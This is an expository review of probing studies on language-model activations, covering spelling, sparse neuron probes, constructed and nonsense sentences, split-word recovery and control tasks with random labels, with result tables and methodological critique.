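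The study also included control tasks, in which each word form gets a random label. Probes learned these labels about as well as the lexemes, but scored 0.4–0.6 lower on them than on inflections. This makes sense because a probe has to learn most lexemes word by word, whereas many words share an inflection. The early lexeme scores are therefore good evidence that a probe can tell words apart, but not that the model groups "walk" with "walked".

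Probes on the output of attention alone reached only 0.2–0.4 for lexemes in the middle layers, compared with 0.6–0.9 for the residual stream. The word's identity therefore seems to persist mainly because the residual stream carries it forward, with attention contributing little. The study also found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations, because a few entries had become very large. The largest reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Probes could still decode inflection in these layers, so a feature can be easy to decode even if it accounts for almost none of the variation.

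### What token activations contain about spelling

A token's spelling doesn't depend on context, but the model never receives the letters. It looks up the embedding of "cat" as a single vector instead of computing it from c, a and t. A probe for a letter can therefore succeed on tokens outside its training set only if the embeddings of tokens that share the letter have something in common.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a small non-linear probe for each letter to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. Half the tokens in each dataset contained the letter, and all forms of a word went into the same split. The table gives the average F1 over the 26 letters, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the embeddings and for random vectors used in their place.

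| Source of embeddings | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 67.6 | 49.6 |

A probe on random vectors does no better than guessing because what it memorises about one vector doesn't apply to another. A probe on GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, does better than guessing, which suggests that some spelling can be inferred from usage. For example, about 12% of American English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe for "y" can improve its score by detecting adverbs. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this by training a classifier on grammatical features alone. It did better than the probe on random vectors but could not account for all the spelling information in the embeddings. They argue that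 models also learn about spelling because tokenizers split related words in different places.

The order of the letters is harder to recover. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) trained a small generator to spell out a whole token from its embedding. It could spell up to a third of the vocabulary from the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2, according to a later summary in *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026). Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained a separate non-linear probe for each of the first five letters. On embeddings from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probe for the first letter was more than 80% accurate, and accuracy declined with each later letter. On a fourth model, Amber, even the first letter was hard to recover.

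The models themselves were more accurate than the probes. Given a few examples, all four spelled the first letter correctly over 94% of the time and stayed above 70% up to the fifth. Hiraoka and Inui therefore also probed the activations from which the model was about to produce each letter. Probe accuracy typically rose in the early layers, dipped, and then climbed sharply, at around 45% of the depth in Llama 3 8B. By the final layer, it closely matched the model's own spelling accuracy. These late-layer scores come from a different position than the embedding scores, one where the letter is the model's next output, so the probe may only be reading the upcoming prediction.

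Acharya and colleagues separated the two cases in 16 models. They placed a word in a neutral sentence, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and trained linear probes on the word's own tokens. In other prompts they asked for a property of the word and probed the position where the model would answer. They compared each probe with a *word-only floor*, the best accuracy of simple predictors given only facts such as the word's length or its set of letters. Probes for the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter beat the floor in all 16 models. The embedding alone accounted for 73% of the advantage over the floor for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent letter, but only 53–56% for the first.

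At the answer position, decodability of the last letter showed a bump at about 10% of the depth, which was similar in models of every size, and a second rise in the later half, which was much larger in bigger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was less decodable at the answer position than at the word (0.257 above the floor against 0.307). In the 14-billion-parameter phi-4, it was more decodable at the answer position (0.434 against 0.344). Reporting only the best layer would mix the early signal, which hardly depends on scale, with the later, scale-dependent one.

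The result was different for word length, even though a word's length depends no more on context than its last letter does. Probes on the word's last token beat the floor by only 0.003, but probes at the answer position, after a question about length and three solved examples, beat it by 0.383. A label can therefore be a fixed property of the string and still not be linearly decodable until the task requires it.

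Studies have reached different conclusions about whether linear probes can read spelling from embeddings. Hiraoka and Inui chose non-linear probes because a linear classifier had failed, whereas Acharya and colleagues succeeded with linear probes and just 800 examples per task. Part of the difference may come from how Acharya and colleagues split their data. They held out whole words but not tokens, so a held-out word could end in a token that the probe had already seen, such as "ing". They acknowledge that some of their last-letter result may reflect this overlap. The overlap probably doesn't explain everything, because many common English words are single tokens in these models.

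Linear probes clearly work deeper in the network. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained linear first-letter probes on Gemma-2-2B's activations for a word in a prompt that asked for its first letter. They compared the probes with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn without labels to break an activation into a few active components, called latents. For each letter, they used the latent best aligned with the probe, and none of the autoencoders matched the probes' F1.

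In layer 3, an autoencoder latent that seemed to detect words starting with "s" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not respond to "short". Another latent, specific to the word "short", responded instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe direction as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with s" signal. The labelled probe found one direction for the letter, while the autoencoder split the feature between a general latent and latents for exceptions. The linear probe is better for testing a known feature, but its success doesn't mean that an unsupervised method will recover that feature as a single direction.

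Chanin and colleagues put solved examples before the word in their prompts, so the model might have extracted the first letter only because the context called for it. Results from Acharya and colleagues make this less likely. They found that putting a question before the word made its spelling no easier to decode at the word than an arbitrary change of wording did. Even changing "The word" to "In the word" shifted accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05, so smaller differences between prompts are weak evidence of a real effect.

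### Probes restricted to a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe can combine thousands of weak clues. Gurnee and colleagues limited this by using *k-sparse probes*, linear classifiers with at most $k$ nonzero weights. They applied these probes to the neurons of Pythia, a family of decoders trained on the same text in the same order. With $k = 1$, the probe amounts to a threshold on a single neuron. A high score then means that one neuron nearly matches the feature, which is a stronger result than finding some direction that does.

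The difficulty is choosing the neurons. A layer of the largest Pythia model in the study has 16,384 of them, which makes about 134 million possible pairs. The cheapest method ranks each neuron $j$ by how much its average activation $a_{ij}$ differs between the positive tokens $P$ and the negative tokens $N$:

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}\right|.$$

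The researcher keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and trains an ordinary probe on them. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with more elaborate methods, including an optimiser that, given enough time, can prove it has found the best subset. The table shows F1 on held-out data, taken at the best layer and averaged over models and features.

| How the neurons were chosen | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
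|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in a full probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimiser, one-minute limit | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron did better on average than eight random ones, and the simple difference in means was nearly as good as the optimiser. Information about these features is so widespread that even a few random neurons predict them fairly well. A high score from a probe with thousands of weights is therefore weak evidence about how the model organises a feature.

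Prefixes and suffixes were an exception. Probes with many neurons could detect them fairly accurately, but probes with only a few could not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need a dedicated neuron because the token's embedding already contains the information. That can't be true of all context-free features, because some of the simplest properties of the token string did have sparse representations, which were sometimes sparser in the smallest models. Another exception was a set of true and false factual statements, for which accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% at the best layer. The researchers think the probe detected the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

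For grammar, they probed 16 parts of speech and 29 dependency relations, which describe a word's role in the sentence, such as subject or object. The neurons they found often only partly matched linguists' categories. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best match for "passive verb" responded to every passive verb (high recall), but also to neighbouring prepositions and to participles that modify a noun (low precision). A neuron selected for "verb" had high precision but low recall. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passives or to some participles. A probe with many weights could combine such neurons into a good detector of verbs, and its score would not show that the model divides verbs differently from linguists.

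Compound words gave the clearest test of context. To probe for "social security", the researchers used 2,000 passages ending in that phrase, 4,000 in which "social" preceded a different word, and 4,000 in which "security" followed a different word. They probed the last token. A detector for the word "security" would flag all 2,000 positives and 4,000 of the negatives, for an F1 of 0.5. But many individual neurons separated "social security" from the negatives almost perfectly.

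On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons were *polysemantic*, meaning that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from the other word combinations almost completely, because the three had few other triggers in common. The context had clearly affected the representation, but no single neuron represented the phrase on its own.

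### Neurons for French and for Go code

Neurons for features of a whole document were easier to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over each text and probed for the language of parliamentary speeches, the programming language of code files, and the source of a document. They found neurons that responded almost only in one context, such as French text, Go code, or US patents.

A French neuron could simply be detecting French words. Most tokens in a French speech are much more common in French than in any other language, so the current token alone predicts the label well. The Go neuron is stronger evidence that a neuron uses context, because the comparison holds the token constant. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but a neuron in the seventh layer of the 1-billion-parameter model responded to it only in Go code. The token's embedding is identical in every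 language, so the difference must have come from the earlier text.

The neurons didn't match the document labels exactly. Many of the code neurons were inactive inside comments, and the French neuron responded to French names in English text. In both cases, the neuron arguably tracked the local language more accurately than the label did. The speeches also shared a style and a range of subjects, so, as Gurnee and colleagues note, a probe could have picked up style or topic instead of language. Setting one of these neurons to zero mainly worsened the model's predictions in the matching context, which is some evidence that the neurons track that context.

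The seven Pythia models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. For each feature, the researchers reduced $k$ from 256 to 1 and recorded the best F1 across layers. Larger models generally needed fewer neurons to reach a given score for programming languages and facts about people. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size.

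Gurnee and colleagues propose two opposing effects of model size. Larger models can learn rarer features and may have dedicated neurons for some of them. They can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a large one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons in the large model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

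Taking the best score across layers also favours deep models somewhat, because a model with 32 layers has more chances to score high by luck than a model with six. The effect is probably small. In the spelling experiments of Acharya and colleagues, choosing the layer on the test data raised accuracy by at most 0.019 compared with choosing it on separate data, and the gain was no larger for deeper models.

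### Labels that later words decide

A decoder's causal mask prevents a token's representation from using later words, so probe accuracy has a ceiling below 100% for some labels that depend on those words, such as the part of speech of "love" at the start of a sentence. Grammatical roles can also depend on later words. Universal Dependencies distinguishes the subject of an active verb from the subject of a passive one, so "letter" has different labels in "The letter arrived" and "The letter was sent", although the text up to that word is the same.

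If $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to and including position $t$, the best accuracy that any probe can achieve there is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y p(y \mid x_{\le t})\right],$$

the average probability of the likeliest label given the text so far. If 30% of the sentences beginning "The letter" turned out to be passive, no probe could be right more than 70% of the time on those tokens. A curve that levels off at 0.7 might mean that the model represents voice poorly, or that it has extracted everything the text allows. The curve is the same in either case.

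If a probe at such a token does better than always guessing the most common answer, that result also needs careful interpretation. "Letter" is more likely than "boy" to be the subject of "was sent", so a probe could predict passives fairly well from the noun alone. The probe would then be decoding an expectation about the rest of the sentence, and it would be misleading to call this a representation of the passive.

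The usual remedy is to probe at a token by which the model has seen all the evidence. For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues probed the second word. They kept only pairs in which the second word followed the first less than 30% of the time, so at "social" the best guess would usually be that "security" was not coming. For grammatical roles, a researcher could probe the verb instead of the subject and test whether the verb's activation shows what kind of subject it has. But that is a different feature, and a good score for it doesn't show that the subject's own activation ever carries the label, because the subject's activation is fixed before the model processes the verb.

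The mask can also be useful. In the neutral sentences of Acharya and colleagues, only "The word" and a quotation mark came before the word's tokens. The mask prevented later text from affecting those tokens, so what the probe found had to come from the word or that short prefix.

### Sentence constructions in BERT

BERT, as an encoder, has no such ceiling, because every token can draw on the whole sentence. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, probed it for four types of sentence construction:

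| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Resultative | She painted the wall red |
| Caused motion | He pushed the cart into the garage |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book |
| Way | He fought his way to the top |

They searched the fiction sections of two large corpora, checked the results by hand, and kept 200 sentences of each type. At each layer, they trained linear classifiers to identify the construction from the activation of one token, which was the subject, the verb, the object, a determiner, or the [CLS] token that BERT places at the start of every input. Chance accuracy was 25%. All the probes were at or near chance at layer 1, rose above 90% at layer 2, and stayed above 90% through layer 12.

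The constructions also differ in their words, so such a jump doesn't by itself show that BERT assembles an abstract pattern in a single step. In the fourth class the object is always "way". The search patterns required an adjective after the noun for resultatives, a preposition or adverb for most caused-motion sentences, and a pronoun directly after the verb for many of the ditransitives. Attention can carry any of these cues to the subject, so a subject probe could succeed by detecting whether the sentence contains "way", "into" or "him". Verbs are another cue, since "give" and "tell" are typical of ditransitives, and cross-validation over sentences allows the same verb to appear in both the training and test data. A classifier given only the unordered words of each sentence would show how well these cues predict the construction, but Liu and Wu do not report one.

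The object's score near 25% at layer 1 is hard to explain. A probe could identify every sentence in the fourth class from the word "way" and guess among the other three, which would give it 50% accuracy, and the lexicality study found that token identity is easiest to decode in the earliest layers. Chance performance would make sense for the opening marker, which has the same embedding in every sentence, but for the object it suggests a problem with the measurement at layer 1. The high scores from layer 2 onward are better supported than the jump from layer 1 to layer 2. They show that information about the construction, or about words that reveal it, reaches every part of the sentence in the early layers.

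Liu and Wu also used the activation of the opening marker to measure how tightly the sentences of each type clustered. Separation was greatest at layer 4, two layers after the linear probes had passed 90% accuracy. The layer that represents constructions "best" therefore depends on the measure, particularly when accuracy is too close to its maximum to distinguish between layers.

### What the curves leave open

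A feature can become easier to decode in later layers even when it doesn't depend on context, so a rising curve doesn't by itself show that the model is adding context. The first letter of a word is the same in every sentence, yet in the experiments of Acharya and colleagues, about half the probe's advantage over the word-only floor appeared only after the embedding layer. The intermediate layers had made information about the word easier for a linear probe to read. The same could happen with parts of speech, since a layer might make a word's usual part of speech easier to decode without using the neighbouring words.

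A flat curve is just as ambiguous. The inflection scores in *Model Internal Sleuthing* barely changed with depth. The residual stream may have carried information from the embedding through every layer, or later layers may have recomputed the inflection from the sentence. For a word such as "walked", both usually give the same label. Only words like "put" and "sheep", whose form doesn't determine the inflection, could distinguish the two explanations, and these make up a small part of ordinary text.

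An average over natural text can even hide a complete change in what the probe relies on. In English, giving each word its most frequent part of speech is right for about 90% of tokens. Two layers with the same overall accuracy could divide their successes between the usual and unusual cases as follows, in an invented example:

| | Usual part of speech (90% of tokens) | Unusual part of speech (10%) | Overall |
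|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 99% | 50% | 94.1% |
| Layer B | 95% | 86% | 94.1% |

At layer A, the probe mostly follows the word's usual label and gets half the exceptions wrong. At layer B, it relies far more on the sentence. A plot of accuracy against depth would not show this difference, because the probe's overall accuracy is the same at both layers.

Scoring the unusual tokens separately would reveal the difference, but in natural text these tokens have their own typical neighbours. "Love" as a noun often follows "the", "of" or "in", so a probe may be able to classify it correctly from information about the preceding word alone. Correct answers on such tokens show that the activation contains some information from the context, but not that the model has analysed the structure of the sentence.

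## Probes on constructed sentences that remove word cues

In ordinary text, most words have a usual label, so a probe can score well while barely using the context. Researchers can prevent this by constructing sentences in which the word alone does not determine the label. For example, if every sentence in a dataset contains "love", and it is a verb in half of them, any rule that uses only the token is right half the time, and a probe must use the context to do better.

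Cues in the rest of the text, such as "the" before "love", are harder to remove. Studies differ mainly in how many of these cues they remove, and removing more makes the text less like the model's training data.

### Word pairs such as "social security"

The compound-word dataset of Gurnee and colleagues contained 21 phrases that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors", "living room" and "side effects". The researchers chose them by hand from the thousand most common pairs of alphabetic words in the test portion of The Pile, after dropping pairs in which either word was a good predictor of the other. Each passage had 24 tokens, with the probed token last.

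| Passage ends in | Example | Passages per pair | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY | social security | 2,000 | yes |
| XW | social media | 4,000 | no |
| ZY | national security | 4,000 | no |

(The whole collection has 167,959 passages, not 210,000, so some pairs must have had fewer.)

A detector for only one of the two words fails on one group of negatives, so only the combination identifies the positives. The word cue is weaker here but still present, because only the ZY passages share the probed token with the positives. When the last token is "media", for example, that token alone determines the label. The label's entropy is 0.72 bits and falls to 0.55 bits once the token is known, so the token provides about a quarter of the information needed to determine the label.

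An ordinary linear probe could classify every passage correctly even if the model had no representation of the phrase, by adding a signal for "security" to a trace of "social", as with the red triangles. A one-neuron probe can't combine signals like this, because the model's training fixed the neuron's weights. The near-perfect separation by single neurons is therefore evidence that the model represents the phrase. Recall was higher than precision for all of these neurons, so the few errors were mainly false positives.

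In wider text, these neurons were polysemantic. One in the second layer of the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven". When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest responses, 16 of the top 20 were on the piece "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". The negative examples, such as "prime minister" and "risk factors", contained none of these other triggers, so the neuron's polysemanticity could not lower its F1.

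The researchers argue that using one neuron for several word pairs does the model little harm, because only one word pair can end at any given token. A neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" never has to signal both at once, and a second neuron with different triggers can distinguish them. This is why the sum of three neurons could isolate "social security".

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the neurons with random combinations of neurons. The 50 best neurons in a layer predicted the pairs better than the 50 best random combinations, which suggests that these features align with individual neurons to some extent. But they call the task "easy". A probe only has to distinguish "social security" from phrases that share a word with it, and the rest of the passage contains clues. For example, a passage that ends in "social security" is more likely to mention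 pensions than one that ends in "national security".

### Reading a neighbour's features from one word

In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) removed topic cues by giving every sentence the same five-word form, as in "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained a probe to predict a feature of one word from the vector of another, such as whether the subject is plural from the vector for "questioned". The noun features were number, gender and whether the noun is animate. The verb features were tense, whether the verb describes a change or a state, and whether it has a matching intransitive use, as "melt" does in "the ice melted". Each dataset had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences with balanced labels.

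Present-tense verbs would have revealed the subject's number ("the lawyer questions", "the lawyers question"), so the sentences for that task used only the past tense. Klafka and Ettinger then checked for remaining cues with probes on GloVe vectors, which ignore context, and on GPT, an early decoder. The GloVe probes performed at chance on every word except the one with the feature, and the GPT probes performed at chance on every word before the feature word. GPT's vector for the second "the" can carry information about all of "The lawyer questioned the", so chance performance there means that those four words together held no usable clue to the object.

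Probes on GPT's representations of the verb and later words predicted the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly. Animacy was easier to decode from these words than from the subject. In BERT, number and animacy were easy to decode from most words, but accuracy for the subject's gender was only about 75% on every word except the subject. The results were much the same in longer sentences such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", so closeness to the subject doesn't explain them.

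The reported probes had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so the results show that the features can be decoded, but not that a linear probe could do it. The probes may also have memorised labels for individual words. Each task had 100 target words in 5,000 sentences, or about 50 sentences per word, and Klafka and Ettinger don't describe holding out words. A probe could therefore detect a trace of "waitress" in the verb's vector and output the memorised label. In a separate test, probes picked the subject from 30 candidates far more accurately than chance but well short of perfectly, so memorisation can't easily explain the near-perfect scores on number, though it could explain 75% on gender. The design also doesn't show what the language model's training contributed, since attention with random weights would mix neighbouring words into a vector too.

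### Grammar in nonsense sentences

Five-word sentences are too simple for most questions about syntax. To study more complex structure, researchers replace the words in real sentences that annotators have already parsed. They follow the example of Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. They replaced a word only when they had a pseudoword that matched its part of speech. The resulting "Jabberwocky sentences" keep the grammatical analysis of the originals, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

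They used two probes, both of which estimate how many steps apart two words are in the tree of grammatical relations. The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d(i,j),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$. The perceptron probe learns distances for which the shortest set of links that joins all the words reproduces the correct tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained both on normal text.

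On the Jabberwocky sentences, the perceptron probe found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links than on ordinary sentences, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT beat the one built on context-free word vectors by 20.4 points. The structural probe, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances, did worse. BERT's lead over a baseline that gives every sentence of the same length the same tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

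The probes had evidently relied in part on what the words mean. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell decline to draw a conclusion about how much syntax the models represent. A probe trained only on sensible text may do badly on nonsense even if the model represents the syntax, and they had too few pseudowords to train on nonsense as well. Tokenizers also probably split pseudowords into unfamiliar pieces, which adds a difficulty unrelated to syntax. Some word cues that could help the probes also remain, since the pseudowords have regular English endings and "-ed" still suggests a past-tense verb.

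In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) also trained probes on nonsense sentences made of real words. They replaced a third or two thirds of the tokens in the Penn Treebank with words that occur elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to the word they depend on, and the same kinds of dependents. In one version, "Chairman of Elsevier" became "growth without Elsevier". Linear probes on the activations of adjacent words predicted labels from which the researchers could rebuild the full tree of phrases.

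Their headline result is an F1 of 82.6 for RoBERTa against 51.4 for a network with random weights. That comparison comes from the original treebank, not from the nonsense sentences, for which the scores were lower:

| Training text | Test text | RoBERTa | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| One third replaced | Original | 80.9 | 49.6 |
| One third replaced | One third replaced | 77.8 | 46.1 |
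| Two thirds replaced | Original | 78.3 | 47.9 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 44.7 |

Replacing two thirds of the tokens lowered RoBERTa's score by 9.8 points and the random network's by 6.7, so RoBERTa's lead shrank only from 31.2 to 28.1 points. Most of the advantage from training therefore doesn't depend on sensible meaning. A probe trained on the most heavily altered text scored only 4.3 points lower on normal sentences than a probe trained on normal sentences (fourth row). Some of the remaining loss may be unrelated to meaning, because the substitutions probably made some sentences ungrammatical. The gap between original and altered text also narrowed as the training set grew from 10,000 to 38,000 sentences.

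Arps and colleagues also found that the neurons most useful for locating phrases overlapped little between the original and altered text. They suggest that different neurons carry syntax and meaning. This inference is weak because almost any 20–30% of the neurons worked about as well as the whole set, so two training runs can easily select different subsets.

Replacing the words in a sentence keeps the word order, which a probe can also exploit. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes for Mistral-7B, Llama 2-7B and BERT-large on the English Web Treebank and tested them on 80,000 generated sentences. They varied the distance between subject and verb by inserting adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, accuracy on the subject-verb link had already fallen by about 0.4 on a scale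 from 0 to 1. In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

The probes were far more sensitive to the layout of a sentence than to the predictability of its words, which made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text join adjacent words, which may have taught the probes to favour neighbours. The probes still recovered more structure than raw distances between activations or a baseline that uses only word order. Short links dominate natural text, so an average over it would have hidden how often the probes fail on longer links.

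### Words split into pieces

The same design works for tokens within words. The token "ing" ends many real words, so it can't by itself show whether the whole string is a word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among them, keeping each token in a position where it normally occurs. Their probe labels an activation by its four nearest neighbours in the training set, so it isn't linear. On the last token in Llama 2-7B, its accuracy at telling words from nonwords started near chance and peaked at 89% in layer 13. On the second-to-last token of longer words, its accuracy reached only 61%.

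Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model recognises whole words, not just pieces that often occur together. Their comparison doesn't fully separate these explanations. At the last piece, the model has one more combination of pieces to use than at the piece before. Real words also appear in its training text, while few of the shuffled ones do, so "is a word" and "is a familiar sequence" are nearly the same label.

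In June 2026, Busigin and Pinter used a linear probe for a related question: when a word that normally has one token arrives in pieces, will the model recover the word? They measured success by the cosine similarity, in the second-to-last layer, between the activation for the last piece and the activation for the intact word. The top fifth of split words counted as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and they discarded the 60% in between. The probe is the direction between the two class means,

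$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} \rVert},$$

and an activation's score is its projection onto $\hat d$.

At the third layer of Llama 2-7B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was at chance (0.49–0.52). Across twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context. All twelve are small by current standards, with at most 7.1 billion parameters.

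The shuffled labels show that the fitting procedure doesn't produce high held-out scores by itself. They don't rule out word cues, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and every cue, including the identity of the last piece. The last piece could be a strong cue, since in several of the published examples the failed split ends in a single letter ("corpo" and "r", "show" and "n") and the successful one in a longer piece ("cor" and "por", "sh" and "own"). Cross-validation kept each word in one fold, but different words can share a last piece. However, the AUROC rose over the first layers, which suggests that the probe uses more than the piece itself.

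Busigin and Pinter trained the probe on the ranked words, but they could have run a stricter test with the 6,409 word pairs they had collected for their experiments on the mechanism. The words in each pair have the same last piece but different outcomes. For example, Llama 2-7B recovers "poor" from "po" and "or" but doesn't recover "error" from "err" and "or". The last piece alone can't distinguish the two words, so a probe that did well on these pairs would have to use information from the first piece.

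Discarding the middle of the ranking also raises the score. If the probe's scores and the similarities followed a bivariate normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.94 between the extreme fifths would correspond to about 0.80 between the upper and lower halves of all the words. The method also excludes rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits, because it compares each word with an intact version. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that merging arguably matters most for these words.

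### Unnatural text and narrow negatives

A low score on constructed text can mean that earlier scores depended on word cues, or that the model itself handles such text badly. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether language models understand the meaning of sentence constructions, suggests that the second explanation is a serious possibility. Replacing real words with pseudowords lowered scores markedly for every construction, to only slightly above chance. *CxMP* tested the models' behaviour without a probe, so a weak probe can't explain the low scores. Nonsense sentences made of real words, as in the treebank of Arps and colleagues, probably avoid some of this difficulty.

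When the negatives are narrow, a probe may score highly by learning something specific to one set of contrasts. Testing it on a different set gives a rough measure of how much its accuracy depends on the original set. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) ran this test in 25 models, on probes that classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon also worked on others, so they had learned something general. But their accuracy was higher on the phenomenon used in training, by 14.0% on average at the critical region of the sentence and by 6.64% at its end.

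Researchers can also train probes on controlled sentences and test them on freer ones. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), probes trained on controlled descriptions of spatial layouts did much better than chance, and better than an untrained baseline, on more varied descriptions in English, French, Italian and Spanish. However, a language model wrote the varied descriptions, which covered the same subject, so this is only a first step towards testing probes on natural text.

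The split-word probe passed a harder version of this test, but only in the early layers. At the third layer of Llama 2-7B, the direction that Busigin and Pinter fitted to isolated words had an AUROC of 0.91 on other words in Wikipedia sentences. Its AUROC declined in later layers, falling below 0.7 in three of the twelve models. Probes fitted to words in sentences did much better at the same depths, so the later layers still carried the information, but in a different direction from the one fitted to isolated words.

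## Control tasks with random labels

A *control task* measures how well a probe could do by memorising words. It leaves the text unchanged, whereas constructed sentences remove word cues from the data. The researcher gives each word type a random label, trains the same kind of probe on these labels, and compares its score with the score on the real task. The language model can't have learned the labels, because the researcher invents them after its training. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

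### The procedure

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each word type $v$, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with each tag as likely as it is among the tokens of the real data. Call it $C(v)$.
2. Relabel the training and test text so that every instance of $v$ has the label $C(v)$.
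3. Train a probe of the same design, with the same settings, on the same activations and the new labels.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

If the control task randomly assigns "love" the tag "adverb", the word counts as an adverb in both "they love music" and "their love of music". Neither the sentence nor English grammar helps predict this tag. When tags are drawn in proportion to their real frequency, always guessing the most common tag scores about the same on the control task as on the real tagging task.

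Control accuracy has a ceiling, because no probe can work out the random label of a word that was missing from the training data. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belong to types that occur in the training set, and the most common label covers a share $m$ of the tokens, the best expected accuracy is

$$s + (1-s)\,m.$$

With $s = 0.97$ and $m = 0.13$, for example, the ceiling is 97.4%.

Some tasks need a different kind of random label. Hewitt and Liang also probed for dependency edges, where the probe must identify the word that a given word depends on. The answer is a position in the sentence, so the number of possible answers varies with sentence length. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

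### Results for ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers and 1,024-dimensional activations. They compared linear probes with MLP probes, which have one or two hidden layers and can learn non-linear boundaries. The table gives part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer, as percentages. Dropout randomly sets some of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training.

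| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The standard linear and MLP probes differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP probe could fit almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo's representations already separated words by part of speech.

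Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a linear classifier can give arbitrary labels to 1,025 points, unless the points lie in a special arrangement, and the thousand most common words account for well over half of running English text. The instances of a word form a cluster instead of a single point, which makes the task harder, but a linear probe still has the capacity to memorise many frequent words.

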